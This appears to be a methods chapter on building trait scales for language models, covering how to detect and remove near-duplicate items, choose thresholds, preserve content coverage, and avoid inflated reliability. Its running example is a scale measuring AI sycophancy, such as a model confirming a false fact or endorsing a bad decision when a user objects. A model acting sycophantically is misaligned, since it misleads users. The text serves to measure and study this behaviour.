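Similarity values also have no common scale across embedding models. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, compared the items of a standard personality questionnaire using five models. The similarities spanned a range of 0.82 with one model and 0.14 with another. A cutoff of 0.75 that is strict for one model can therefore be meaningless for another, and changing the model also changes which items a filter keeps.

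Lists of pairs are hard to read when one idea recurs often, because ten versions of an idea form 45 pairs. Clustering puts similar items into groups, which depend on the rule for joining a group. Suppose items A and B have a similarity of 0.85, B and C also have 0.85, A and C have 0.60, and the cutoff is 0.80. Under single linkage, an item joins a group if it is close enough to any member, so all three are grouped together. Under complete linkage, it has to be close enough to every member, so either A or C is left out.

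Single linkage can build long chains of items, for example from a false fact to a quiz, from the quiz to an exam, and from the exam to a complaint about a grade. The items at the ends of a chain may have little in common, so complete linkage is safer for deciding which items to remove. Single linkage is useful for finding a setting that a generator has overused. With either method, the sizes of the groups show whether the repetition is spread over many ideas or concentrated in one.

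### Unique variable analysis

Items on the same scale should resemble one another somewhat, since they measure the same trait. Network methods flag pairs that are more alike than the rest of the scale would explain. The filter in Russell-Lasalandra and Golino's prompting experiment used one such method, unique variable analysis.

Psychologists designed the method for answers to questionnaires, where each item has one score per respondent. Russell-Lasalandra, Golino and colleagues (2026), in *The Ultimate Tutorial for AI-driven Scale Development in Generative Psychometrics*, apply it to items that nobody has answered yet. In their software, AIGENIE, the numbers in an item's embedding take the place of the respondents' scores. The procedure has five steps:

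1. Build a network in which each item is a node. The weight of the connection between two items is their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for all the other items. A statistical penalty, the graphical lasso, sets the weakest connections to zero.
2. Compute the weighted topological overlap of every pair, which combines the direct connection between two items with the connections they share.
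3. Flag every pair whose overlap exceeds a cutoff.
4. Keep one item from each flagged group and remove the others.
5. Repeat the analysis on the remaining items until it flags no more pairs.

The teaching chapter *Exploratory Graph Analysis* gives this formula for the overlap of items i and j:

overlap = (Σ a_iu × a_uj + a_ij) / (min(k_i, k_j) + 1 − a_ij)

Here a_ij is the weight of the connection between i and j. The sum runs over every other item u, and k_i is the total weight of item i's connections.

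Suppose the direct connection between i and j has a weight of 0.3, and both connect to a third item with a weight of 0.3 and to a fourth with a weight of 0.2. Each then has a total weight of 0.8. The shared connections add 0.09 + 0.04 to the direct weight of 0.3, so the overlap is 0.43 / 1.5, or 0.29. If i and j had equally strong connections to different items, the shared connections would add nothing and the overlap would be 0.3 / 1.5, or 0.20.

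The usual cutoff of 0.25 separates these two cases. The manual page for the software that runs the method, EGAnet's *Unique Variable Analysis*, recommends this value based on simulations that Christensen, Garrido and Golino published in 2023. It also advises users to leave the cutoff unchanged and read the printed results, which group pairs above 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30. The simulations generated questionnaire answers, so they don't show that 0.25 is right for embeddings.

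From a pair, the automatic procedure described in the manual keeps the item whose highest overlap with any item outside the pair is lower. From a larger group, it keeps the item with the highest average overlap with the other members, which is roughly the most typical version.

The teaching chapter applies the method to 2,800 people's answers to 25 personality items. Only one pair, "Get angry easily" and "Get irritated easily", had an overlap above 0.25, at 0.431. The next highest was 0.226. The software suggested keeping the item about irritation, but whether to remove either one depends on the trait being measured. *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* points out that closely matched items suit a narrow trait such as angry hostility but not a broad one such as neuroticism.

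Some researchers add further conditions before they call a pair redundant. *The Longitudinal Interplay Between Loneliness and Depressive Symptoms During Late Childhood* required an overlap above 0.25 on both occasions when the children answered, and a meaningful overlap in content. Researchers who use embeddings could similarly require two models to flag the same pair.

A less obvious problem is that the method can miss large groups of repeats, because a partial correlation discounts whatever the other items explain. Take m items that all correlate at r with one another and not at all with anything else. Without the lasso penalty, every connection in the group has the weight

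r / (1 + (m − 2) × r)

and the overlap formula reduces to the same value. With r = 0.9, two near-duplicates have an overlap of 0.90 and four have 0.32. Five have 0.24, which is already below the cutoff, and forty have only 0.03. A scale made of forty versions of one question could therefore pass without a single flag.

Real groups are less uniform, so some pairs usually stand out, as the many removals in the prompting experiment show. It is still sensible to remove exact copies and obvious paraphrases before building the network. AIGENIE also analyses each trait separately, so it can't find a scene that two scales share.

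### Scores for a whole set

A single number for the whole set is useful for comparing two prompts or two generators. The simplest is the average similarity over all pairs, but it can be low even when there are many duplicates. If a 40-item scale consists of 20 unrelated questions that each appear twice, only 20 of its 780 pairs are duplicates, and the average similarity is 0.03. The nearest-neighbour similarity, which is each item's similarity to the item most like it, averages 1 for the same scale. An average of 1 shows that every item has a copy, but not whether the scale has 20 distinct questions or only one.

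The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2022, estimates the number of distinct items. It starts with a table of the similarities between all n items, including each item's similarity of 1 with itself, and divides every entry by n. The eigenvalues of this table measure how much of the set lies along each of several independent directions. They add up to 1, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

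Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i × ln λ_i)

Terms with an eigenvalue of zero count as zero. For four items, the calculation works out as follows:

- If all four are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the others are 0. The entropy is 0 and the score is 1.
- If they form two pairs of copies and the pairs are unrelated, two eigenvalues are 1/2. The entropy is ln 2 and the score is 2.
- If all four are unrelated, every eigenvalue is 1/4. The entropy is ln 4 and the score is 4.

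Near-duplicates give values in between. Four items in two pairs, with a similarity of 0.9 within each pair and 0 between the pairs, score about 2.4. The score also depends on the embedding model, so it is safest to compare scores from the same model. For example, if a model gives every pair of unrelated items a similarity of 0.5, four unrelated items score only about 2.9.

The table applies these measures to four invented 40-item scales in which different questions have a similarity of 0.

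| Contents of the scale | Average similarity | Average nearest-neighbour similarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 different questions | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 20 questions, two copies of each | 0.03 | 1 | 20 |
| One question 21 times and 19 others once each | 0.27 | 0.53 | 8.1 |
| One question 40 times | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second and third scales both contain 20 distinct questions, but the third has a much lower Vendi score because one question dominates the scale. That question would also dominate the scale's average.

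The researchers who re-examined Anthropic's risk questions in 2024 proposed two other measures, Embedding Diversity Entropy and Normalized Volume Ratio. For the entropy measure, a program subtracts the average embedding from each item's embedding and computes how much the items vary along each independent direction. It then divides each variance by the total to get a proportion p_i. With d dimensions in the embedding, the measure is

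EDE = −Σ p_i × ln p_i / ln d

A value near 1 means the items vary about equally in every direction. But the formula uses only proportions, so it doesn't measure how far apart the items are. Shrinking every item's distance from the average to a tenth would not change the result. Forty paraphrases of one question can therefore score as high as forty different questions if their small differences point in as many directions.

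The number of items also limits the result, because n items can vary in at most n − 1 directions. With 1,024 dimensions, the maximum is 0.53 for a 40-item scale and 0.75 for a 180-item set. The researchers' own sets had about 180 questions per category, so they cut Anthropic's larger sets down to the same size. Most of their results were around 0.65.

Normalized Volume Ratio measures the size of the box that contains all the embeddings. A program subtracts the lowest value from the highest in each dimension, multiplies these ranges, and compares the product with the volume of a box whose sides all have length 2. It uses logarithms for this calculation and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

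This ratio can't detect exact copies. Suppose three items have the values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 in one dimension, so the range is 0.6. Adding a hundred copies of any of them leaves the lowest value at 0.1 and the highest at 0.7. The same applies in every other dimension, so the ratio doesn't change. But a single item far from the rest can raise the ratio even if the other items are all alike.

On average, the 2024 researchers' new question set hardly differed from Anthropic's on either measure. This doesn't show whether the new set contained fewer duplicates, and the researchers advised caution about both measures. Average nearest-neighbour similarity and the Vendi score are more useful for a trait test, especially together.

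### Choosing a threshold

A similarity cutoff needs to be checked against human judgement. The researcher draws pairs of items from every part of the similarity range, and readers label each pair as a duplicate or not without seeing its similarity score. The readers need the definition of the trait and a shared test, such as whether a model could have a trait-related reason to score differently on the two items. Using two readers is better than using one because their disagreements show which cases the definition leaves unclear.

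If readers labeled pairs drawn at random, they would spend most of their effort on pairs that aren't duplicates. In the table's invented example, about 156 of 10,000 pairs are duplicates, so a random sample of 160 pairs would contain only two or three. The readers instead label 40 pairs from each of four bands.

| Cosine similarity | Pairs in the band | Duplicates among 40 labelled pairs | Estimated duplicates in the band |
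|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 40 | 36 | 36 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 120 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 600 | 4 | 60 |
| Below 0.7 | 9,240 | 0 | 0 |

At a cutoff of 0.9, the program would flag 40 pairs, four of them wrongly, and miss about 120 duplicates. At 0.8, it would flag 160 pairs, about 64 of them wrongly, and miss about 60. At 0.7, it would catch nearly all the known duplicates, but about 600 of its 760 flags would be wrong.

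The last row shows no duplicates among 40 labelled pairs, but at the usual 95% confidence level the true rate could still be as high as 7%, which would mean more than 600 duplicates in that band. Labelling 300 pairs without finding a duplicate would lower the limit to about 1%, or 92 duplicates. It is therefore worth labelling more pairs from the largest band, particularly those just below the cutoff.

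The best similarity cutoff depends on what happens to flagged items. If a person reviews them before any are deleted, a low cutoff only adds reviewing time. If a program deletes them automatically, a low cutoff may remove situations needed to test the trait.

Published checks can be much less thorough than this. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) used language models to turn answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 training examples, each with a user's question and two contrasting replies. To check whether the models reused templates, the researchers grouped survey participants with similar demographics and values, then compared the questions written for people in the same group. Of 150,070 pairs of questions, 3.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.75, and the researchers concluded that there was no significant collapse into templates.

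The researchers supported the cutoff by inspecting one pair of questions at that level of similarity. In both, someone in Zimbabwe wonders whether to fight if war breaks out. One person has elderly parents and family land to look after, and the other is a mother of two and her household's only earner. The researchers judged that the questions shared a broad theme but differed in scenario and details.

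One such pair shows that two questions with a similarity of 0.75 can be different, but not how many duplicates lie above or below the cutoff. Statistically, one non-duplicate is compatible with a duplicate rate of up to 95% at that similarity. Whether two questions count as duplicates also depends on what they are used for. These two may be different enough for training data, but in a test of how a model weighs country against family, they pose nearly the same choice.

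The 3.3% is also hard to interpret, because a small share of pairs can involve a large share of the questions. In the invented scale with two copies of 20 questions, only 2.6% of pairs are duplicates, yet every question has a copy. The share of questions with at least one close neighbour would be more informative. Comparing similar participants was a sensible way to look for repeats, but it misses templates that recur across groups, such as the same dilemma written for a Brazilian and a Japanese participant.

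### From similar text to similar answers

Similar wording in two items matters for a scale mainly if respondents also answer them alike. Hommel and Arslan tested this connection for human respondents. They fine-tuned a general-purpose embedding model to predict how strongly answers to two survey items correlate, and named the result SurveyBot3000. The training data included 74,339 pairs of items with known correlations.

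The final test was a registered report, meaning reviewers approved the plan before the researchers collected the data. It used 246 items from many areas of psychology, which form 30,135 pairs. Accuracy here means the correlation between the predicted and observed values. The table includes the original embedding model for comparison.

| Predicted from text | SurveyBot3000 (95% interval) | Original embedding model |
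|---|---|---|
| Correlations between items | 0.59 (0.58 to 0.60) | 0.33 |
| Reliabilities (alpha) | 0.84 (0.79 to 0.90) | 0.64 |
| Correlations between scales | 0.84 (0.82 to 0.87) | 0.50 |

The SurveyBot3000 figures include a correction for sampling error. Vuorre (2025) reports an uncorrected value of 0.83 for scales in the editor's recommendation, *Using large language models to predict relationships among survey scales and items*. The correction makes little difference to this result or the other two.

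The researchers' planned rules for excluding careless respondents would have left only 136 of 470 people, so they relaxed the rules and kept 387. The accuracy for items stayed between 0.57 and 0.59 under the rules they tried.

An accuracy of 0.59 means that the text accounts for about 35% of the variation in item correlations, which is enough to help choose items to examine but not to decide which to delete. The predictions were more precise for pairs with predicted correlations above 0.60, where most near-duplicates should fall. Before correction, accuracy ranged by subject from 0.34 for attitude items to 0.75 for items about work. Accuracy for reliabilities was higher than it would be for ordinary scales because the test included 200 scales made of randomly chosen items. It was 0.64 for the 57 real scales alone.

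Negation is one reason ordinary embeddings do poorly. Cosine similarity can range from −1 to 1, but embeddings of sentences rarely produce negative values. Shared words, subject and grammatical form raise the similarity even when two items are opposites. Hommel and Arslan found that "I am the life of the party" had a similarity of 0.32 with "I make friends easily" and 0.35 with "I keep in the background", although people who agree with the first item tend to reject the last. To correct this, they first trained their model, SurveyBot3000, on about 570,000 sentence pairs, giving contradictory pairs a negative similarity. The model still got the sign wrong for 16% of its negative predictions and 19% of its positive ones.

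Pellert and colleagues developed a simpler method, SQuID, which needs no training. It averages the embeddings of all items in a questionnaire and subtracts that average from each one, which removes much of what the items have in common. Suppose, for simplicity, that each embedding has only two numbers, and that two items favouring short answers both have the embedding (3, 1) while two rejecting them have (3, −1). The cosine similarity between opposite items is 0.8. Subtracting the average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the similarity becomes −1.

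On a questionnaire with 57 items about 19 human values, the similarities between values that SQuID computed from text alone correlated at 0.74 with those from people in 49 countries. SQuID also considerably widened the range of similarities on three personality questionnaires, but a wider range doesn't show that the new negative similarities belong to the right pairs. The researchers left open how to handle reverse-keyed items, since an embedding has no obvious equivalent of subtracting a rating from the top of the scale.

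SQuID can hide duplicates if it subtracts the average embedding of a single scale, because this also removes the situation that all the scale's items share. If the remaining embeddings have equal length, the average similarity among n items is always −1 / (n − 1). For a 40-item scale, that is about −0.03, whether the scale contains forty paraphrases or forty different situations. Subtracting the average of the whole battery instead avoids most of this problem.

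Many test builders will find it simpler to keep the ordinary embeddings and compare regular and reverse-keyed items only within their own group. A filter that compares across the two groups may delete an item that the builder added to counter respondents' tendency to agree. A separate check for opposites is still worthwhile, because a scale made of twenty statements and their negations covers only twenty ideas.

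All these results concern human answers, and there seems to be no comparable test on language models' answers. The link might be stronger for models if they respond more directly to wording than people do, or it might be weaker because models react to features that have little to do with an item's meaning, such as the change of format in Contreras's study.

A researcher with enough respondents can run the test on an existing battery by computing the cosine similarity of every pair of items and the correlation between the models' scores on each pair, then correlating the two lists. The number of models limits the test's precision. Correlations between two unrelated items would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for 80 independent respondents and about 0.21 for 24. Model variants that share a starting point are not fully independent, so the true error is probably larger.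 Reverse-keyed items should keep their original scores for this test, because flipping them would hide cases where an item and its negation have high cosine similarity but receive opposite answers.

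## Removing duplicates without losing content

A similarity filter compares items only with one another, so it can delete the last item on some part of a trait without warning. To prevent this, the researcher needs to lay out what the trait includes in a grid before deleting anything. They then remove duplicates within each cell, count what is left, and write new items where too few remain.

### A 40-item scale, step by step

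Suppose a model has written 40 items about sycophancy. The first step is to turn the definition of sycophancy into a grid. The rows can be the same five behaviours as in the grid for writing items, from confirming a false fact to keeping quiet about a problem the user hasn't mentioned. The columns are two situations: the user states their view once, or the user objects to the model's first answer. Dividing the situations by pressure is better than dividing them by place, such as school or work, because a model that is honest at first may still back down when the user objects.

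Published classifications of situations can also supply columns. *HEART-Bench* (2026) tests whether models make decisions that fit an assigned personality. It tags each of its 64 scenarios with a stage of life and one dimension of DIAMONDS, a psychological scheme that describes situations by features such as duty, adversity and deception.

Next, at least two people assign every item to a cell. The instructions for expert reviewers in *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) are a good example to follow. Each psychologist chooses the one facet of a trait that a situation shows best and gives a one-sentence reason, without consulting the others. A situation fits well if it forces a choice that high and low scorers would make differently. The reviewers may answer "None of the above" only for completely irrelevant situations, but someone cleaning up a generated scale should probably use that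 answer more freely, since a weak item makes its cell look better filled than it is.

An embedding model may not reliably match items to the right cell descriptions. *Self-report measures of subjective time* (Bonifácio, Cabral-Carvalho and Cravo, 2026) compared the definitions behind 30 published questionnaires with their items. In 47% of cases, the definition was closer to another questionnaire's items than to its own. Some of those questionnaires may really have drifted from their definitions, but the similarities alone can't show which.

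The researcher looks for near-duplicates only after that, one cell at a time. It makes sense to keep the item in each group that should best separate high scorers from low scorers. Items in different cells may also share a scene, such as the same business plan with a first request in one and an objection in the other. Deleting either would remove content, so it is better to give one a new scene. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) applies a similar idea to large banks of test questions, separating repetition in how questions are presented from what they measure.

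The table shows invented counts for the 40 items, with a target of four per cell.

| Behaviour | Situation | Items at first | After removing duplicates | New items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms a false fact | View stated once | 14 | 5 | 0 |
| Confirms a false fact | User objects | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Adopts the user's opinion | View stated once | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Adopts the user's opinion | User objects | 2 | 2 | 2 |
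| Overpraises the user's work | View stated once | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Overpraises the user's work | User objects | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Endorses a bad decision | View stated once | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Endorses a bad decision | User objects | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Ignores an unmentioned problem | View stated once | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Ignores an unmentioned problem | User objects | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The first count adds up to 38 because two items, including the plain request for Australia's capital, fit no cell. Removing those two items and 18 near-duplicates leaves 20. Eight of these still concern facts, and two cells are empty. The researcher sets aside one surplus item from the first cell and writes 21 new ones, which brings the scale back to 40. The researcher then assigns the new items to cells and checks them for duplicates in the same way as before.

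Removing duplicates only partly corrects the balance. Say a model scores 10 on every item about facts and 60 on every other item. Its average is 32 on the original 38 relevant items, 40 after the duplicates are removed, and 50 once every cell has four items. A developer who worries mainly about false facts may choose to have more items about facts than about other topics, but should set the targets before seeing any model's results.

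*Development of a theory-informed questionnaire to assess the acceptability of healthcare interventions* used a similar procedure. The researchers found no literal duplicates among 138 existing items, but they removed 107 that did not meet their criteria and wrote 34 new ones from their construct definitions. Eight judges then assessed the resulting 65 items against seven definitions. More than half of the 65 were new, so careful selection from the existing items would not have been enough.

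### Varied items can still miss part of a trait

Low similarity among the items doesn't show that they cover the trait. In each of forty items, a user could insist on a false fact about a different subject, such as cooking, tax law or medieval history. The texts would have little in common, and the Vendi score would be high, but every item would belong in the top row of the grid.

Irrelevant items increase variety too. Replacing ten duplicates with unrelated requests, such as for a recipe or a train timetable, could raise the Vendi score more than replacing them with good sycophancy items, which would have more in common with the rest of the scale. The textbook chapter *Unified validity and threats* points out that an outline of the test's intended content can reveal both omissions and irrelevant material.

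Requiring different characters in every item has the same weakness. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) used a model to write 30 scenarios for each of several areas of emotional support, and no two scenarios in an area could share both the user's occupation and cultural context. A nurse in Brazil and an engineer in Japan could still bring the same problem, so two judge models also rejected scenarios that repeated an earlier one in structure or content. That check finds repeats, but it can't detect a kind of problem missing from all 30 scenarios.

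*SynAE* (2026), a framework for checking synthetic test data for AI agents, combines the Vendi score with a measure of variety over attributes the user specifies, such as the city and type of attraction in a travel request. The second measure is easier to act on, because a person can add a missing city.

Davidson, Seguin and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning-Driven Synthetic Data Generation and Evaluation*, compared embedding distance and category coverage as measures of diversity on sets of exam questions and technical problems. They had a model divide each subject into a tree of categories and assign every question to the closest one. The real datasets were sometimes more varied than the synthetic ones and sometimes less, by average distance between embeddings, but they nearly always covered fewer categories. The coverage comparison favoured the synthetic questions because a model had written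 them from the same category trees. Even so, the results show that embedding distance and coverage can rank the same datasets differently.

Davidson and colleagues also compared model-generated category trees with six that experts had written. For abstract subjects, such as types of harmful content, a single prompt to Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered only about half of the experts' categories. Asking several times and having the model criticise and revise the proposals raised this to 78% and added many relevant categories that the experts had left out. Current models may do better, but it seems sensible to have a person and a model draft the grid separately and then merge the two.

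### What survives depends on the filter

Brooks (2026), in *What Reaches Expert Review?*, examined how filtering changes the content of a generated scale. The items were statements about the Big Five personality traits, with four attributes per trait, such as curious and creative for openness. Two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 3 27B, wrote the items from two sets of instructions. One set named the attributes, and the other described them through behaviour and banned their names from the items. Brooks ran every combination of model, instructions and trait 20 times, which made 400 generation tasks of 80 items each (20 per attribute), or 32,000 items in total.

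Brooks then represented all the items with five embedding models and filtered each task's 80 items in two steps, as AIGENIE does. The first step was unique variable analysis with a cutoff of 0.20. The second step sorted the remaining items into groups, repeated the sorting 100 times on resampled data, and dropped items that landed in their original group less than 75% of the time. Brooks ran this stability check with two network methods, the graphical lasso and the triangulated maximally filtered graph (TMFG), which keeps a fixed number of strong connections.

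The table gives averages per task. The last two columns show how well the TMFG groups matched the four intended attributes, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Embedding model | Items kept of 80, graphical lasso | Items kept of 80, TMFG | Match before filtering | Match after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-M3 | 60.0 | 38.1 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 63.6 | 45.3 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
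| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 62.0 | 44.0 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 63.6 | 49.1 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 63.3 | 51.1 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

Which items were kept depended heavily on the embedding model. For each pair of models, Brooks divided the number of items kept under both by the number kept under either. This overlap averaged between 0.41 and 0.57 with TMFG, depending on the pair, and between 0.67 and 0.76 with the graphical lasso.

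Even these figures overstate the agreement, because some overlap arises by chance. The pair with an overlap of 0.41 kept about 44 and 38 of the 80 items and shared roughly 24. Two random selections of those sizes would share 21 on average. The graphical lasso's higher overlap comes largely from keeping more items, since random selections of the same sizes would overlap by about 0.62 to 0.66.

Some of this disagreement may be harmless, because it hardly matters which of two paraphrases survives, but Brooks did not check how often that was the case. Losing every item for an attribute is a more serious problem. With TMFG, BGE-M3 removed all 20 items for 119 of 1,596 attributes (7.5%), and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so for 27 of 1,600 (1.7%). The first total is lower because one run did not finish. With the graphical lasso, between 0.2% and 1.3% of attributes lost all their items.

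Removing duplicates was only part of the filtering. According to Brooks's totals, unique variable analysis removed about 10% of the items as duplicates. The stability check, which removes items that keep changing groups, removed about 12% more with the graphical lasso and 33% more with TMFG. An item that keeps changing groups may lie between two attributes without being redundant, so a researcher who only wants to remove duplicates can stop after unique variable analysis.

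Brooks also assembled 40-item candidate forms, the sets that a human expert would review, with two items for each of the 20 attributes. The program ranked the surviving items by how much closer they were to their own attribute's description than to the description of any other attribute of the trait. Every form that Brooks could evaluate covered all 20 attributes, but forms built with different embedding models shared a median of only 6 of their 40 items.

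Six shared picks is well above chance, since random picks would share fewer than one. Each attribute began with 400 candidates, so a small difference in ranking could change which two came first. The large supply also explains why the forms had no gaps, even though some of the tasks behind them had lost an attribute. A researcher with a single pool of 80 items would not have this many spares. No person or model answered any of the items, so it is unknown whether switching forms would change a test result.

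### A better structure with less content

In the table above, the match between the groups and the intended attributes improved for every embedding model. It improved most with BGE-M3, which also kept the fewest items and left many attributes with none. The match can improve despite these losses because, after filtering, the program calculates it using only the remaining items.

Suppose the items for three attributes form clean groups, while the 20 items for the fourth are scattered among them. The match is poor at first. The scattered items tend to change groups when the program resamples the data, so the stability check removes them. The remaining 60 items form three groups that correspond exactly to their three attributes, and the match rises to 1 because the missing attribute has no misplaced items left to lower the score.

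Counting the groups doesn't reliably reveal the loss either. If one attribute disappears and the items for another split into two groups, the program still finds the expected four. With TMFG and Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the filtered items formed four groups in 311 of the 400 tasks, but only 106 of those matched the attributes perfectly. An entire attribute had disappeared in six of the 311, which is rare, but neither the number of groups nor a high match would have identified those six.

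Default settings can make this worse. Unless the user picks a network method, the software tries both and returns the result that better matches the intended attributes, according to its manual, *AIGENIE* (Russell-Lasalandra, Christensen and Golino, 2026). In Brooks's data, the average match after filtering was higher with TMFG than with the graphical lasso for all five embedding models. Choosing by that score would therefore tend to select TMFG, which discarded more content.

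*Testing and Validating Green Dental Laboratory ‘Knowledge, Attitude, and Practice’ (KAP) Scale* describes a similar problem in a questionnaire for people. Four reverse-worded items about attitudes to green practice correlated weakly with the others and formed a separate factor, probably because of their negative wording. Dropping them produced a clearer structure, but the scale lost its items about the financial and practical burdens of going green.

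### Precautions when filtering

The grid should be final before anyone runs the filter. Otherwise it is easy to redefine the trait to match the items that remain. Cell assignments also should not depend on the filter's embedding model. One of Brooks's items, about acknowledging another person's superior skill, was closest to humility in three embedding models and to compassion in the other two.

It also helps to repeat the filtering with a second embedding model and compare the deleted items and the count in every cell. A person can then read the cases on which the two models disagree. Keeping only the items that pass every check can discard many items. When Brooks kept only the items that both network methods retained, the pool shrank by 35%, and the resulting forms did not consistently have fewer wording problems.

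A more direct check for trait tests of language models is to give both filtered versions of the scale to a few models and see whether the models' scores or rankings change. This costs far less than recruiting people to answer two questionnaires.

Adding new items can also change which old ones are selected. In a trial with two traits, Brooks increased the pools from 80 to 100 items, ran the filter again, and picked two items per attribute. Of the items that were picked only after the increase, 68% had already been in the smaller pools. Someone filling a few empty cells should therefore compare the new items only with others in those cells and keep earlier decisions, unless there is a reason to review the whole scale.

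A published scale should come with a list of the removed items, including each one's cell, the step that removed it, and the item it supposedly duplicated. Without this list, a reader can't tell whether an empty cell was empty from the start or lost its items to the filter. AIGENIE doesn't return the original pool by default, so users have to turn on the keep.org option before running it.

### Repeated wording and repeated concepts

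After refilling, each cell in the sycophancy example has four items about the same behaviour in the same situation. This repetition is intentional because one item is a poor sample of a behaviour. *Grammatical Redundancy in Scales* (Alley, Kadolkar and colleagues) distinguishes such conceptual redundancy from grammatical redundancy, in which items have nearly identical wording.

In a scale for brevity, "I keep my answers short", "I keep my replies short" and "I keep my responses short" are redundant because they differ only in a synonym. If the last two are replaced with "I leave out background that nobody asked for" and "I stop once I have answered the question", the scale still measures brevity but covers more of the behaviors involved. A model could easily do one of these and not another, for instance by leaving out the background but then adding three offers of further help.

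The team's procedure, ConGRe, is meant to reduce the first kind of repetition but not the second. It measures how repetitive the wording is with indices from linguistics, which test writers can apply before anyone has answered the items. The researchers provide benchmarks for the indices and conclude that scales can have less repetitive wording without losing their usual psychometric quality.

ConGRe needs some care with generated scenarios. A model can lower the grammatical redundancy without adding content by rewriting one situation, such as the teacher who wants a wrong quiz sheet approved, in many grammatical forms. The grid doesn't fully solve this, because all those versions would fall in the same cell, so someone still has to check what each item adds to the others.

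Bonifácio and colleagues applied that question to whole questionnaires. Three questionnaires about time pressure had similar embeddings, and all three covered feeling rushed, but one also covered boredom and another how accurately people estimate time. They consider overlap normal when measures sample neighbouring parts of a broad construct, and a problem when there is no principled account of how the measures differ. The same standard works for two items in a cell.

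### Keeping paraphrases on purpose

Some of the deleted paraphrases are still useful because they can show whether a model's answer depends on the wording. For example, a model might correct a user who "insists" that Sydney is the capital of Australia but agree with one who is "adamant" about it. Its score on either version is then a poor measure of sycophancy, and a scale with only one wording per situation can't detect this.

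*Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, which gives guidelines for human questionnaires, recommends that each item reflect a distinct facet. But it also notes that a single version of an item may measure less accurately and that redundant items can improve reliability. The main objection to redundant items is that people get tired and drop out. Language models don't, so paraphrases mostly add computing time and the work of checking that they mean the same thing.

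The paraphrases belong in a separate set with its own score. A researcher might choose one item from each of the ten cells and write four more versions of it, keeping the facts, stakes and amount of pressure the same. The trait score would still use only the original 40 items. Alternatively, the researcher can average the five versions into one item score before calculating the trait score, which reduces the influence of any single wording without giving the situation five times the weight.

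To measure consistency, the researcher has to separate the effect of wording from the randomness in a model's answers. Suppose five versions of an item, with ten runs each, have average scores of 20, 25, 60, 30 and 65. The variance of these averages is 437.5. If repeated runs of a single version have a standard deviation of 15 points, their variance is 225, and an average of ten runs has a variance of 22.5 from randomness alone. That leaves

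437.5 − 22.5 = 415

for the wording, which is a standard deviation of about 20 points. This model's answers depend heavily on phrasing. If the averages had been 38, 42, 40, 37 and 43, their variance would be 6.5, less than randomness alone would be expected to produce, and there would be no sign of a wording effect.

Consistency can differ between cells, so it helps to report it for each cell. A model may respond the same way to every version of a false fact but change its verdict on a business plan when the user describes it in slightly different words. Low consistency in the business plan cell would be a reason to average over several wordings, or add more items, before comparing models on that cell.

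## How repeated items inflate internal consistency

Replacing near-duplicate items with more varied ones can make a scale a better measure of a trait, but it often lowers Cronbach's alpha. A researcher who replaces eight paraphrases in a ten-item scale with eight new situations might see alpha fall from 0.90 to 0.71 and conclude that the old version was better. The two scales below have these alphas, and the repetitive one is a much worse measure of the trait.

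### Two ten-item scales

Suppose each item's scores have a variance of 1 across the tested models, from three unrelated sources. The trait accounts for 0.2, the item's own wording and situation account for 0.6 (its specific variance), and randomness in a model's answers accounts for the remaining 0.2 (error).

Two items about different situations have only the trait in common, so they correlate at 0.20. Two near-duplicates also have wording or a situation in common, which can add as much as 0.60 and raise the correlation to 0.80.

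One scale has ten items about ten situations. Every pair correlates at 0.20, so the usual formula gives

alpha = 10 × 0.20 / (1 + 9 × 0.20) = 2 / 2.8 = 0.71

The other scale has only two situations, with five near-duplicates of each. Five items form 10 pairs, so 20 of the scale's 45 pairs lie within a group and correlate at 0.80. The other 25 pairs combine items from both groups and correlate at 0.20. The average correlation is

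(20 × 0.80 + 25 × 0.20) / 45 = 21 / 45 = 0.467

and alpha is

alpha = 10 × 0.467 / (1 + 9 × 0.467) = 4.67 / 5.2 = 0.90

The scale has gone from acceptable to excellent by the common rule of thumb. We can see what its scores measure by splitting the variance of the ten-item total into components. A component shared by n items contributes n² times its variance in one item, because it moves them all in the same direction, while a component specific to one item contributes its variance only once.

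| Source of variance in the total | Ten distinct items | Two groups of five |
|---|---|---|
| Trait | 10² × 0.2 = 20 | 10² × 0.2 = 20 |
| Wording and situation | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 2 × 5² × 0.6 = 30 |
| Error | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 |
| Total | 28 | 52 |
| Share due to the trait | 20 / 28 = 0.71 | 20 / 52 = 0.38 |

In the scale of distinct items, alpha equals the trait's share of the variance, because the trait is the only thing that makes the items correlate. In the repetitive scale, alpha also includes the variance from the two shared situations, which contribute more to the score than the trait does.

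The correlation between a score and the trait is the square root of the trait's share of the score's variance, so it falls from 0.85 for the varied scale to 0.62 for the repetitive one. If a behaviour in real use correlated at 0.50 with the varied scale, it would correlate at only about 0.37 with the repetitive one, assuming the behaviour is unrelated to the two repeated situations. Researchers often correct such a correlation for unreliability by dividing it by the square root of alpha. This gives the correct value of 0.59 for the varied scale, but only 0.39 for the repetitive one, because its alpha is so high that the division barely changes the correlation.

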